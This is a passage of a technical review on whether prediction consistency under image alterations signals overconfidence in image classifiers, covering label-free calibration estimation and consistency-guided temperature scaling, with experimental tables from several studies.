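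Combining consistency with confidence gave a larger improvement on corruptions where overconfidence was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 19 corruptions. The four kinds of noise can't fully explain this, because the correlation would be only about 0.5 if they came first in both rankings and the other 15 corruptions were ranked at random. This is some of the best evidence for a link between consistency and overconfidence, but it specifically supports the claim that consistency is more informative where confidence is more inflated. It doesn't show that inconsistent predictions cause the inflation.

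To combine the scores, the researchers needed labelled images to fit the weights. The gain under noise depended heavily on which images they used:

| Images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC under noise |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | +0.13 |
| The other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Only corruptions other than noise | +0.002 |

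When they held out all blur corruptions in the same way, the combination performed 0.046 worse on them than confidence features alone. It performed 0.012 worse when they held out digital artefacts.

The consistency score needs no labels, and under noise it beat the margin without any fitting. But users cannot tell from the score when to trust it. A combination of consistency and margin learned under blur or fog gives consistency the wrong weight under noise, and the same problem arises in an unseen domain.

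Consistency was far more informative than confidence on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it, but only by giving up most successful attacks.

Consistency compared less favourably with confidence at detecting unfamiliar images. Kalita and Singh mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from other datasets and used each score to tell them apart. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.841 for house numbers and 0.844 for CIFAR-100, while confidence had 0.890 and 0.853. When faint noise was the only change to the images, consistency beat confidence on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.910, but not on CIFAR-100. The classifier's predictions on unfamiliar images are evidently not always unusually unstable.

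### A signal from the network's features

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a similar redundancy without altering any images. They studied penultimate features, the numbers the last layer uses to compute the logits. A vision transformer may have 768 of them. At any given point, small movements in 767 of the 768 directions leave confidence unchanged, so the features can hold a lot of information that confidence doesn't reflect.

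Most of the information in the feature-based scores was already in softmax confidence. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, improved the scores' AUROC by 5.6 points when they were used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they were combined with confidence. The remaining useful information came from the part of the features outside the main directions of variation. The CANARY detector measures how far this part lies from the same part of the features of correctly classified training images with the same predicted class.

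CANARY helped more where confidence was worse at ranking mistakes. In two versions of the same transformer that differed mainly in how well confidence ranked mistakes, the gain was 0.42 points for the worse version and 0.08 for the better one. This may explain part of the pattern on CIFAR-10-C. The margin ranked mistakes much less well under noise than on clean images, so any second score could add more.

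Unlike Kalita and Singh's combination, CANARY kept its gains on new kinds of images. Shin and Kim fitted its one weight on ordinary validation images, then tested it on 385 combinations of network and shifted data. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of confidence in 379 of them and was at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. The gains were largest on natural shifts, including a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. So the original image can contain information about mistakes on new domains that confidence doesn't capture, and this information can sometimes be extracted without altered versions of the image.

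### The conflict with the PACS finding

The result at fixed margin seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who found more overconfidence among images with high logit variance on PACS. The two measures are closely related. With one altered version and $K$ classes,

$$\mathrm{LV} = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{4K}$$

so ranking images by logit variance is the same as ranking them by the length of the displacement. With several versions the two can differ, but they should usually agree. Kalita and Singh therefore tested something very close to the PACS measure, and on clean images it was almost useless once they fixed the margin.

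The PACS analysis did not control for margin, which may explain part of the conflict, but not all of it, since the reliability diagrams there compare images at similar confidence. One objection to the PACS analysis is that logit variance might just sort images by margin. Kalita and Singh's work weakens this objection, because displacement was nearly unrelated to margin in their frozen convolutional networks, though the same may not hold for the network used on PACS.

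The change of domain is a more likely explanation. The PACS images came from a domain absent from training, on which the network was often badly overconfident. This setting resembles the noise experiments more than the clean ones, so consistency should probably add some information. That isn't guaranteed, since consistency did no better than the margin on most corruptions.

Style swaps may also differ from mild pixel changes. Giving a sketch the texture statistics of a photograph moves its features towards the training data, much as blurring moves a noisy image towards a clean one. A prediction that depended on the sketch's unusual statistics might then change. If so, style swaps would reveal mistakes on sketches for the same reason that blur revealed them on noisy images. Neither study tested this, and it wouldn't explain why Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern with random content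 noise, which doesn't make an image more like the training data.

Kalita and Singh's study also has limits. It is a preprint from October 2026, most of its images are small, and its corrupted photographs are a poor substitute for drawings or paintings. It has better controls than the other study, but it doesn't overturn a result about style on an unseen domain. To settle the matter, someone would have to sort held-out PACS images by margin and check, within each group, whether a style swap changes the wrong predictions more than the correct ones.

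Even if consistency added nothing to softmax confidence for ranking predictions within each domain, it could still help detect overconfidence on a whole domain. Nearly all of Kalita and Singh's image-level tests measure ranking, not calibration. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.97 a classifier is right on 98% of photographs and 70% of sketches, and that an alteration changes 2% of its predictions on photographs and 20% on sketches. Suppose also that within each domain, right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change. In an equal mixture of photographs and sketches, accuracy is still about 73% among predictions that change and 85% among those that don't, because most of the changes come from sketches. The high rate of changes on sketches could warn that confidence there is too high, even though the changes wouldn't show which sketches the classifier gets wrong.

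## Whether a model's average consistency predicts its calibration error

To estimate overconfidence on a new domain from a high rate of changed predictions, a tester has to know how average consistency relates to accuracy or calibration error across whole models and datasets.

### From predicted accuracy to the signed gap

Mean confidence needs no labels, so accuracy is the only unknown in the signed gap. If average consistency predicts accuracy, the tester can estimate the gap as

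$$\widehat{\text{gap}} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{predicted accuracy}$$

An error in the predicted accuracy shifts the estimated gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 0.90 on sketches and an accuracy of 0.70. If the tester predicts an accuracy of 0.75, the estimated gap is 0.15 instead of 0.20, which still clearly indicates overconfidence. On paintings, the classifier has the same mean confidence but an accuracy of 0.87. If the prediction is again 0.05 too high, the estimated gap is −0.02 instead of 0.03, and the classifier wrongly appears underconfident. Even a correct estimate gives only a minimum for the ECE.

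Some researchers use mean confidence itself as the predicted accuracy. This cannot help estimate the gap, because the estimated gap is then always zero. But the error of that prediction equals the size of the signed gap, so mean confidence is a useful baseline for published comparisons. If an accuracy estimator has a larger average error than mean confidence, its estimates of the gap are worse than assuming that every classifier is calibrated.

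### Effective invariance as a predictor of accuracy

Deng and colleagues provided the main early evidence that consistency predicts accuracy. They tested 150 ImageNet classifiers: 100 trained only on ImageNet, 15 also trained on unlabelled images, and 35 pre-trained on larger datasets. They used ordinary validation images and seven shifted test sets: three re-collected versions of ImageNet, photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, sketches, heavily blurred images, and artistic renditions. They averaged each classifier's effective invariance under rotation or greyscale conversion over each test set.

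Classifiers with higher invariance tended to be more accurate. The researchers rescaled accuracy to spread out values near 0% and 100%, then measured its Pearson correlation with invariance (1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship). For rotation, the correlation was above 0.91 on most test sets and still above 0.88 on the blurred images and the misclassified photographs, where 83 of the classifiers had an accuracy below 20%. For greyscale, it was 0.90 on ordinary images and 0.94 on artistic renditions.

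These correlations are across different classifiers on the same images, so they help a user choose between classifiers. Predicting one classifier's accuracy on a new domain requires the correlation across datasets. Deng and colleagues measured that correlation for six classifiers on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. It was above 0.93 for three classifiers and above 0.90 for the other three, so a tester could fit a line to labelled corrupted images and use it to predict accuracy on unlabelled ones.

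A high correlation still allows sizeable errors. If a classifier's accuracy varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.93 would leave a typical error of about 7 points, ignoring the rescaling. That error is tolerable for a gap of 20 points but not for one of 5. A line fitted on corrupted photographs would also have to hold for sketches and paintings.

Another difficulty is that effective invariance includes confidence. On shifted images, it followed accuracy more closely than agreement or mean confidence did alone. The Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated with accuracy at −0.86 on ordinary images but only between −0.30 and 0.13 on three shifted test sets. Effective invariance thus gets some of its predictive power on shifted images from confidence. If a classifier becomes more confident on a new domain without becoming more accurate, its effective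 invariance rises wherever its predictions agree. The accuracy predicted from it then rises too, which hides part of the overconfidence.

All of this evidence concerns accuracy, not calibration. Deng and colleagues did not measure calibration error or test the estimated gap.

### Consistency against confidence in an accuracy estimator

Kalita and Singh compared consistency with confidence in another accuracy estimator, average thresholded confidence. The tester chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it on labelled source images equals the error rate on those images. The share of predictions below the same threshold on unlabelled images is the predicted error rate. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 14% of source images, and 14% of its predictions on them have a confidence below 0.55. The threshold is then 0.55, and if 30% of its predictions on new images fall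 below it, the predicted accuracy on those images is 70%.

On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, thresholded confidence estimated accuracy with a mean absolute error of 0.049. When Kalita and Singh replaced confidence with their consistency score, the error rose to 0.124. Mean confidence had an error of 0.091, which is the average size of the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Estimating this gap from consistency would therefore have been less accurate than assuming no gap at all. Using thresholded confidence would have given about half the error of that assumption.

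This test used four networks with frozen ImageNet weights and six mild pixel changes, so style changes on sketches might give a different result. It also tested consistency only with a threshold, not with a fitted line like the one Deng and colleagues' results suggest.

A larger comparison found similar results for disagreement between separately trained networks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested accuracy estimators on 18 combinations of dataset and shift. The average error was 12.3 percentage points for mean confidence, 8.5 for thresholded confidence and 14.9 for the disagreement rate studied by Jiang and colleagues. Disagreement beat mean confidence on nine of the 18 tests but sometimes failed badly, such as on handwritten digits, where it was off by 25 points, compared with 2 for mean confidence.

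Li and colleagues' own method, FRAP, had the lowest average error, at 6.5 points. It uses a second model, CLIP, which was trained on a broad collection of images and captions. FRAP rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the classifier's, then averages the two, giving more weight to the more confident model. It scores how well the classifier's own probabilities match this average and uses that score in place of confidence in the threshold method. Li and colleagues assume that the classes stay the same and only the distribution of images changes. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1 points, so much of FRAP's accuracy doesn't come from CLIP's predictions about the images.

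Even with FRAP, the average error in predicting the signed gap is more than half the gap's average size. Such a prediction could reveal severe overconfidence on a new domain, but it would often get the sign of a small gap wrong.

### Consistency and ECE across models

A tester could skip the accuracy estimate if consistency predicted calibration error directly. Kalita and Singh tested this with four convolutional networks on each of their four datasets. The table averages their results over the four networks.

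| Dataset | Accuracy | Agreement share | Consistency score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.913 | 0.923 | 0.011 |
| STL-10 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.043 |
| Intel-Scene | 0.917 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.016 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.633 | 0.923 | 0.937 | 0.126 |

The networks were slightly more consistent on the retinal scans of OCTMNIST than on CIFAR-10, yet their ECE was more than ten times as high. Over the 16 combinations of network and dataset, average consistency had a correlation of −0.21 with ECE (p = 0.43) and 0.59 with accuracy.

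Sixteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A standard 95% interval for the correlation with ECE runs from about −0.64 to 0.32. Even this interval assumes the combinations are independent, although they come from just four datasets. Most of the ECE values also come from ordinary test sets. OCTMNIST has a shift in class frequencies, but none of the four datasets tests a new style.

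ECE is also the wrong measure for testing a claim about overconfidence, because it counts underconfidence too. On STL-10, the vision transformer Swin-B had an accuracy of 0.980, a high consistency score of 0.982, and an ECE of 0.081. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.020 to this ECE, and at least 0.061 must come from underconfidence. Cases like this weaken the correlation between inconsistency and ECE without contradicting the idea that inconsistency accompanies overconfidence. A better test would use the signed difference between confidence and accuracy.

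Kalita and Singh report mean confidence for four versions of a last layer trained on the features of one CIFAR-10 network, so the signed gap can be calculated. They trained one version normally and stopped training another after only 50 steps. The other two used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the layer, and kept it active during testing.

| Last layer | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Agreement share | Consistency score |
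|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.921 | 0.963 | +0.042 | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Dropout rate 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.892 | +0.025 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| Dropout rate 0.9 | 0.429 | 0.508 | +0.079 | 0.249 | 0.477 |
| 50 training steps | 0.793 | 0.255 | −0.538 | 0.909 | 0.945 |

The under-trained layer looks almost as consistent as the fully trained one, although its confidence is 54 points below its accuracy. Its probabilities are nearly uniform and barely change when the image does, so they score as consistent. Kalita and Singh found the same problem in another under-trained network, which had an ECE of 0.59 and a consistency score of 0.949.

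The dropout layers test overconfidence more directly, and their results are mixed. The least consistent layer was the most overconfident, but the layer with a dropout rate of 0.5 was less consistent and less overconfident than the fully trained one. Dropout itself causes some of the disagreement in both layers, so these results provide little evidence about ordinary classifiers.

The agreement share can't determine calibration by itself. Temperature scaling changes neither the accuracy nor the agreement share of a ten-class network, but it can move mean confidence almost anywhere between 0.1 and 1. Two networks can therefore predict the same class for every version of every image and still have very different signed gaps. Agreement could help estimate the gap only if it predicts accuracy and the tester compares the predicted accuracy with the network's confidence.

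### Stable mistakes on retinal scans

Average consistency can fail to predict calibration error, as it did on OCTMNIST. More than 91% of the four convolutional networks' predictions on the test scans stayed the same under mild changes, but only about 63% were correct. Normal scans make up 47% of the training data and scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, make up 8%, but each of the four classes makes up 25% of the test data. A ResNet-18 with frozen ImageNet weights recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions.

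Kalita and Singh corrected the networks' bias towards classes that were common in training by changing the logit of each class $k$ according to its frequency $\pi_k$ in the two datasets:

$$z_k' = z_k + \log \pi_k^{\text{test}} - \log \pi_k^{\text{train}}$$

This raises the drusen logit by 1.14 and lowers the logit for a normal scan by 0.64. Over 33 runs, including networks with all layers retrained, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The average amount by which consistency exceeded accuracy fell from 0.264 to 0.162, the reduction of about 40% mentioned earlier.

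That correction used the true class frequencies of the test data, which a tester wouldn't know for an unlabelled domain. When Kalita and Singh estimated them from unlabelled scans, the difference fell by only about 15%, to 0.224. The cause of the remaining difference is unclear.

They also produced stable mistakes on purpose, by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data. The share of birds and cats recognised fell from 77% to 9%, while their agreement share fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A change in class frequencies can therefore greatly reduce accuracy with little loss of consistency.

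The difference between consistency and accuracy shows how well a tester could predict accuracy from consistency, although, as Kalita and Singh point out, it is not itself a measure of calibration. On OCTMNIST validation scans, which have the same class frequencies as the training data, the ResNet-18's consistency score was 0.128 higher than its accuracy. A tester who subtracted this difference from the network's consistency score of 0.930 on the test scans would predict an accuracy of 0.80, but the actual accuracy was 0.63. The error of 0.17 is larger than the network's ECE of 0.115 on those scans, and therefore larger than the signed gap the tester wanted to estimate.

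### Estimating calibration error without labels

Any estimate made without labels from the new domain assumes that something stays the same. A tester who predicts accuracy from consistency assumes that the relationship between the two holds in the new domain, which it didn't on OCTMNIST. Other recent estimators make different assumptions and don't compare versions of an input.

An older method fits the OCTMNIST case well. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, assume that class frequencies change but that images within each class keep the same distribution. They weight each labelled source image by how much more common its class is in the new data. Suppose drusen make up 8% of source scans and 25% of new scans, so each drusen scan in the source gets a weight of 3.125. If 2% of all source scans are drusen scans whose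 predicted probability of drusen falls in a particular bin, and 10% of new scans fall in that bin, the estimated share of drusen among those new scans is

$$\frac{3.125 \times 0.02}{0.10} = 0.625$$

The tester compares the share of drusen cases in the bin with the average probability the classifier gave to drusen there. The tester must get the new class frequencies from the classifier's predictions on unlabelled data, and Popordanoska and colleagues obtained better estimates when they used the true frequencies instead. The assumption that a class looks the same across domains is false for PACS, because a sketched horse doesn't look like a photographed one.

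Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption in work on estimating performance without labels. The tester can then give more weight to source images that resemble the new data. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) uses the same assumption to bound the error in a calibration estimate for each unlabelled example, so that a person can label the worst-calibrated examples first.

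Weighting also requires source data that cover the new domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies recalibrating language models that judge other models' answers, states this condition. If the source data contain only photographs, no weighting can make them represent sketches.

Dong and colleagues also assume covariate shift, but they use the second output described earlier, which estimates the probability that a prediction is right. At each confidence level, they average this probability over the images in each domain and take the absolute difference between the two averages. If the classifier is calibrated on the source domain, the source average equals the confidence. The average of these differences over the new images then estimates the calibration error on the new domain, provided the second output is reliable there.

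Penso also starts from an estimate of accuracy on the new domain, but uses it to estimate the ECE rather than the signed gap. He sorts predictions into confidence bins with equal numbers of predictions, then multiplies the source accuracy in each bin by the ratio of estimated overall accuracy on the new domain to overall accuracy on the source domain. If overall accuracy is 0.90 on the source domain and an estimated 0.72 on the new one, the ratio is 0.8, so a source accuracy of 0.99 in the most confident bin becomes 0.79. If mean confidence in that bin is 0.98 on the new domain, the estimated gap there is 0.19.

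This requires accuracy to fall by the same proportion at every confidence level. Penso reports that the ratio was similar across bins in his experiments. If most of the new errors occurred at low confidence, the estimate of overall accuracy could be correct while the ECE estimate was wrong. An error in the overall accuracy estimate would also affect every bin. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) acknowledges that a label-free correction for networks that classify the nodes of a graph has the same weakness, since it can only be as reliable as the accuracy estimator used with it.

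Some accuracy estimators are poorly suited to detecting overconfidence because they rely on confidence being informative. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, calculate how strongly one training step on the new data would change the last layer. Because the new data has no labels, they use the predicted class when confidence is high and a random class when it is low. They assume that most mistakes have low confidence, and their theoretical argument applies to well-calibrated models. A wrong prediction with 0.99 confidence would barely affect their score, because the method treats it as correct.

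*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely predictions spread over the classes. This might reveal that a network almost never predicts drusen, which agreement between versions would not reveal. But the same narrow spread would be correct if drusen were rare in the new data.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) requires a small labelled sample from the same distribution as the unlabelled data, so it avoids assumptions about the shift. The method combines the predictions of several classifiers to infer the likely labels of the remaining examples, then estimates accuracy and ECE.

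A small labelled sample can estimate accuracy better than an elaborate estimator. If a classifier is right on 70% of sketches, a tester who labels 100 random sketches will estimate its accuracy with an average error of about 3.7 points. The best average error in Li and colleagues' main comparison was 6.5 points, although on different data. The sample also gives an estimate of the signed gap that doesn't depend on how the sketches differ from the training images.

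## Experiments that fit a temperature by consistency

Consistency-guided temperature scaling, which Choi and colleagues published in March 2024, needs no images from the new domain, whereas most label-free estimates of calibration error need unlabelled ones. It fits one temperature on labelled source images, choosing it partly so that the network's probabilities stay similar when an image's style or content changes. The correlation between inconsistent predictions and overconfidence on PACS motivated the method.

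In its original tests, on a ResNet-18, the method halved the average ECE on two of four datasets. It isn't clear how much of this improvement depends on consistency, since anything that raised the temperature by a similar amount would have had the same effect.

### The fitting procedure

The method starts with a network trained on the source domains and keeps its weights fixed. It pairs labelled validation images of the same class from those domains, such as a painted horse $i$ and a cartoon horse $j$. The network processes both images up to the end of its first residual block, where the method swaps their style statistics. This produces two mixed feature maps, one with the painted horse's content in the cartoon's style and the other with the cartoon horse's content in the painting's style. The remaining layers turn each map into a prediction.

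For the painted horse, one of these predictions shows the effect of a new style and the other the effect of new content. Two penalties compare them with the original prediction after temperature scaling:

$$L_{\text{style}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i(T)\,\|\,p_i^{\text{style}}\right), \qquad L_{\text{content}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i(T)\,\|\,p_i^{\text{content}}\right)$$

The method adds them to the usual negative log-likelihood and finds the $T$ that minimises the average over the validation images:

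$$L = L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{style}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{content}}$$

Choi and colleagues set the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately for each dataset, using its validation data.

For the cartoon horse, the two mixed predictions swap roles. So if the method uses every pair in both directions, the style and content penalties are not fully independent, because they use the same mixed predictions and differ only in which original each one is compared with.

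### What the penalties do to the temperature

With two classes, it is easy to calculate the temperature that one penalty would choose alone. Suppose the original prediction is (0.98, 0.02) and the prediction in a new style is (0.60, 0.40). The original margin is $\ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89$ and the new one is $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$. The penalty is zero when scaling makes the margins equal:

$$\frac{3.89}{T} = 0.41 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx 9.6$$

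If the new style instead gives (0.40, 0.60), no temperature can make the predictions match, because scaling never moves the first class below 0.5. The penalty keeps falling as $T$ grows, from 0.81 at $T = 1$ towards 0.02, so minimizing it alone would raise the temperature without limit. With more than two classes, the best temperature can be finite even when the predicted class changes, because a very high $T$ also gives probability to classes that have almost none in the new prediction.

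The penalties can also lower the temperature. If the original prediction has a confidence of 0.60 and the changed prediction has a confidence of 0.98 for the same class, the best temperature is about 0.1. But the network was not trained on mixed feature maps and is probably less confident on them than on ordinary source images, so the penalties should usually raise $T$.

The log-likelihood limits how far they can raise it. Suppose the network gives every source image a confidence of 0.98 and is right on 98% of them, and the new style always lowers the probability of the original class to 0.60. Ordinary temperature scaling gives $T = 1$. With the style penalty alone added, the result depends on its weight:

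| Weight of style penalty | Fitted $T$ | Confidence on source images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.64 |

With a weight of 1, the network is underconfident on source images by 16 points. This would be the right correction for an unseen domain where its accuracy is 16 points lower than on source images and its confidence is the same. The loss doesn't measure accuracy on an unseen domain, so the method relies on confidence dropping about as much after a swap between source images as accuracy drops on the new domain.

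The weights therefore largely set the temperature, and source images alone are a poor basis for choosing them. Without the penalties, the fit already gives the best log-likelihood on the validation images, so choosing the weights by that measure would set both to zero. A tester could instead treat each source domain in turn as unseen and choose the weights that work best across them.

A single temperature also can't make the network's predicted labels more consistent, since it leaves every agreement share unchanged. The PACS analysis suggested that inconsistent images should get lower confidence than consistent ones, but the method lowers confidence on both.

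These calculations follow the published equations, which scale the original prediction but not the changed one. They describe the reported results only if the released code does the same. If the code scales both, a very high temperature makes both predictions uniform and removes the penalty, however much they differed before scaling. The penalty would then no longer match the original prediction's confidence to that of the changed one, and only the log-likelihood would keep $T$ from growing without limit.

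### Results on four datasets

Choi and colleagues tested the method on PACS and three other datasets, holding out one domain at a time. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four domains. Digits-DG has handwritten, printed and photographed digits. VLCS combines four photograph collections that share five classes. The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over the four held-out domains and five runs.

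| Temperature fitted on | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 9.83 | 10.47 | 12.55 | 16.93 |
| Source images | 9.06 | 9.79 | 11.08 | 14.00 |
| Nearest cluster of source images | 8.80 | 9.81 | 10.96 | 13.73 |
| Source domains, by regression | 9.50 | 10.30 | 10.85 | 13.08 |
| Perturbed source images | 9.19 | 6.04 | 7.32 | 15.13 |
| Source images, with both consistency penalties | 4.31 | 4.75 | 6.53 | 12.90 |
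| Held-out domain, with labels | 3.60 | 3.05 | 4.74 | 8.69 |

Compared with the ordinary source temperature, the method reduced ECE by 52% on PACS, 51% on Office-Home, 41% on Digits-DG and 8% on VLCS. It had the lowest average ECE among methods that don't use the held-out domain. However, its lead over the regression method on VLCS was only 0.18 points, and the 95% interval for its average was ±0.81. Its advantage over perturbed images on Digits-DG is also uncertain, because the intervals overlap.

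Two of the competing methods choose a temperature for each test image. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) sorts labelled source images into clusters, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives a test image the temperature of the nearest one. The second method uses regression, trained on several source domains, to predict an image's temperature. Neither improved much on the ordinary source temperature.

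Penso's results on one Office-Home task may explain why. He grouped source images by their resemblance to the new domain and found similar accuracy in every group. The source images most like the new domain were thus no harder for the network than the rest, so a temperature fitted to them would also be too low.

### Results for individual domains

Results differ widely between held-out domains, which the averages don't show. "Perturbed" is a 2021 method by Tomani and colleagues that adds noise to the source validation images before fitting $T$.

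| Held-out domain | Uncalibrated | Source | Perturbed | Consistency | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PACS** | | | | | |
| Photo | 1.30 | 1.01 | 15.70 | 8.59 | 1.15 |
| Art painting | 11.07 | 9.70 | 8.24 | 3.20 | 3.82 |
| Cartoon | 12.32 | 11.30 | 6.33 | 3.05 | 5.34 |
| Sketch | 14.62 | 14.21 | 6.49 | 2.38 | 4.07 |
| **Office-Home** | | | | | |
| Art | 12.22 | 11.41 | 7.52 | 4.56 | 3.07 |
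| Clipart | 17.14 | 16.47 | 10.66 | 8.33 | 4.26 |
| Product | 6.27 | 5.54 | 2.96 | 3.24 | 2.28 |
| Real | 6.25 | 5.75 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.59 |
| **Digits-DG** | | | | | |
| MNIST | 1.65 | 1.13 | 7.88 | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST-M | 23.64 | 21.21 | 4.98 | 12.50 | 6.04 |
| SVHN | 18.10 | 16.60 | 4.68 | 9.68 | 6.77 |
| SYN | 6.79 | 5.38 | 11.73 | 1.89 | 4.64 |
| **VLCS** | | | | | |
| Caltech | 2.31 | 5.38 | 18.30 | 11.30 | 2.15 |
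| LabelMe | 32.01 | 29.03 | 23.84 | 24.09 | 15.10 |
| Pascal | 12.68 | 7.01 | 9.04 | 6.01 | 6.96 |
| Sun | 20.71 | 14.57 | 9.32 | 10.18 | 10.53 |

Consistency-guided scaling beat the source temperature on 13 of the 16 domains. On sketches, it cut ECE from 14.21% to 2.38%. But it raised ECE from 1.01% to 8.59% on PACS photos, from 5.38% to 11.30% on Caltech, and slightly on MNIST.

These three domains are also the only ones where the uncalibrated network had an ECE below 2.5%. The network had little overconfidence there, so raising the temperature almost certainly made it underconfident. Choi and colleagues attribute the photo result to the network's ImageNet pre-training. When photos are held out, the method fits its temperature to paintings, cartoons and sketches, which give no indication that photos will be easy to classify.

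Fitting on perturbed images gave a lower ECE than the consistency method on five domains, LabelMe, Sun, Product, MNIST-M and SVHN. Some of these differences are tiny, but on MNIST-M and SVHN the perturbation method roughly halved the remaining calibration error. It did much worse on photos, Caltech, MNIST and SYN. Outside Office-Home, a higher temperature from perturbation would explain most of this pattern, because it would help on very overconfident domains and overcorrect the others. Choi and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the strength of the noise.

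On six domains, the consistency method had a lower ECE than the temperature fitted to the held-out domain with labels. This can happen because the labelled fit minimises the negative log-likelihood, not the ECE, so the result doesn't show that consistency contains more information than the correct labels. The "Held-out" column is therefore a useful comparison but not a lower limit on the ECE.

### Removing parts of the method

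Choi and colleagues also ran the method with only one of the two penalties, and with a simpler penalty that involves no swaps. The simpler penalty reduces the difference between the confidence scores of two unaltered images of the same class.

| Added to the log-likelihood | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.06 | 9.79 | 11.08 | 14.00 |
| Same-class pairs, no swap | 6.27 | 5.25 | 6.96 | 13.70 |
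| Style penalty only | 5.09 | 5.51 | 6.82 | 13.10 |
| Content penalty only | 5.47 | 5.36 | 7.13 | 13.19 |
| Both penalties | 4.31 | 4.75 | 6.53 | 12.90 |

The penalty without swaps achieves about 90% of the full method's improvement on Office-Home and Digits-DG, 59% on PACS and 27% on VLCS. On Office-Home, it does better than either swap penalty alone. Choi and colleagues take its success as support for consistency in general. But confidence can justifiably differ between two images of the same class, and raising the temperature can shrink that difference without using any information about style changes.

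The swaps seem to matter most on PACS, where the style penalty reduces ECE by 1.18 points more than the unaltered pairs do. This is consistent with PACS domains differing mainly in style.

The comparison between style and content is much weaker evidence. Choi and colleagues conclude that style consistency helps more on PACS and Digits-DG, and that content consistency helps more on Office-Home, which has more classes. The differences are only 0.38, 0.31 and 0.15 points, while the full method's 95% intervals on these datasets range from ±0.31 to ±0.93. The two penalties may also raise the temperature by different amounts, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show that one kind of consistency is more important.

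Using both penalties gives the lowest average on all four datasets. However, adding a second penalty increases their total effect on the temperature unless the weights are reduced.

In further tests on PACS, the method improved calibration for networks trained with mixed styles or with noise in the style statistics. Choi and colleagues also trained a network on one domain and used two others for calibration, which lowered its accuracy from 78% to 50%. They report that their method still had a lower ECE than the cluster and regression methods. In this setting, even an ordinary temperature reflects some domain shift, because the calibration images come from domains the network wasn't trained on.

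### Consistency or a higher temperature

For the same network and test images, two methods that choose the same $T$ produce the same confidences and ECE, so any gain from using consistency must come from choosing a better temperature. To show that consistency is useful, an experiment would have to compare it with a simple rule that also raises the temperature.

The most direct control would be to multiply the ordinary source temperature by a constant. A tester could choose the constant on Office-Home, Digits-DG and VLCS, apply it unchanged to PACS, and repeat this with each dataset left out in turn. The consistency weights would have to be chosen the same way. If the multiplied temperature gave an ECE as low as the consistency method's, the style and content changes would have added nothing beyond a general correction for overconfidence. If the consistency method still did better, its penalties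 would contain information about how much correction each domain needs.

Another control would keep the style swaps but drop the comparison between predictions. The source images have labels, so a tester can fit $T$ by the ordinary log-likelihood on the mixed versions. This would directly measure how often the network is right after a swap, which the consistency penalty doesn't do. If a swap lowers the network's confidence from 0.98 to 0.60 but every prediction remains right, the penalty still lowers confidence on the original images. Fitting on perturbed images also uses labels, but with noise instead of style swaps, so its results can't separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of comparing predictions.

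Penso's work suggests that finding a suitable temperature may not require consistency. For networks already adapted to unlabelled images from the new domain, his method chooses the temperature that minimises a label-free estimate of the ECE. This estimate depends on the estimated ratio of accuracy on the new domain to accuracy on the source domain. When he tried a range of ratios on one Office-Home task, the best one gave nearly the same calibration error as a temperature fitted with labels from the new domain, so knowing roughly how far accuracy had fallen was enough on that task.

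The quality of the accuracy estimate affected calibration. Penso compared three ways to estimate accuracy without labels. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, and then the calibration error after scaling, in per cent, calculated with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

| Accuracy estimator | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on altered source images | 3.31 → 8.67 | 4.96 → 7.84 | 3.10 → 7.18 |
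| Thresholded confidence | 5.05 → 10.12 | 3.48 → 5.68 | 4.25 → 8.01 |
| Retraining on predicted labels | 6.26 → 11.55 | 6.30 → 10.20 | 5.91 → 8.63 |
| True accuracy | 0 → 6.24 | 0 → 2.27 | 0 → 5.78 |

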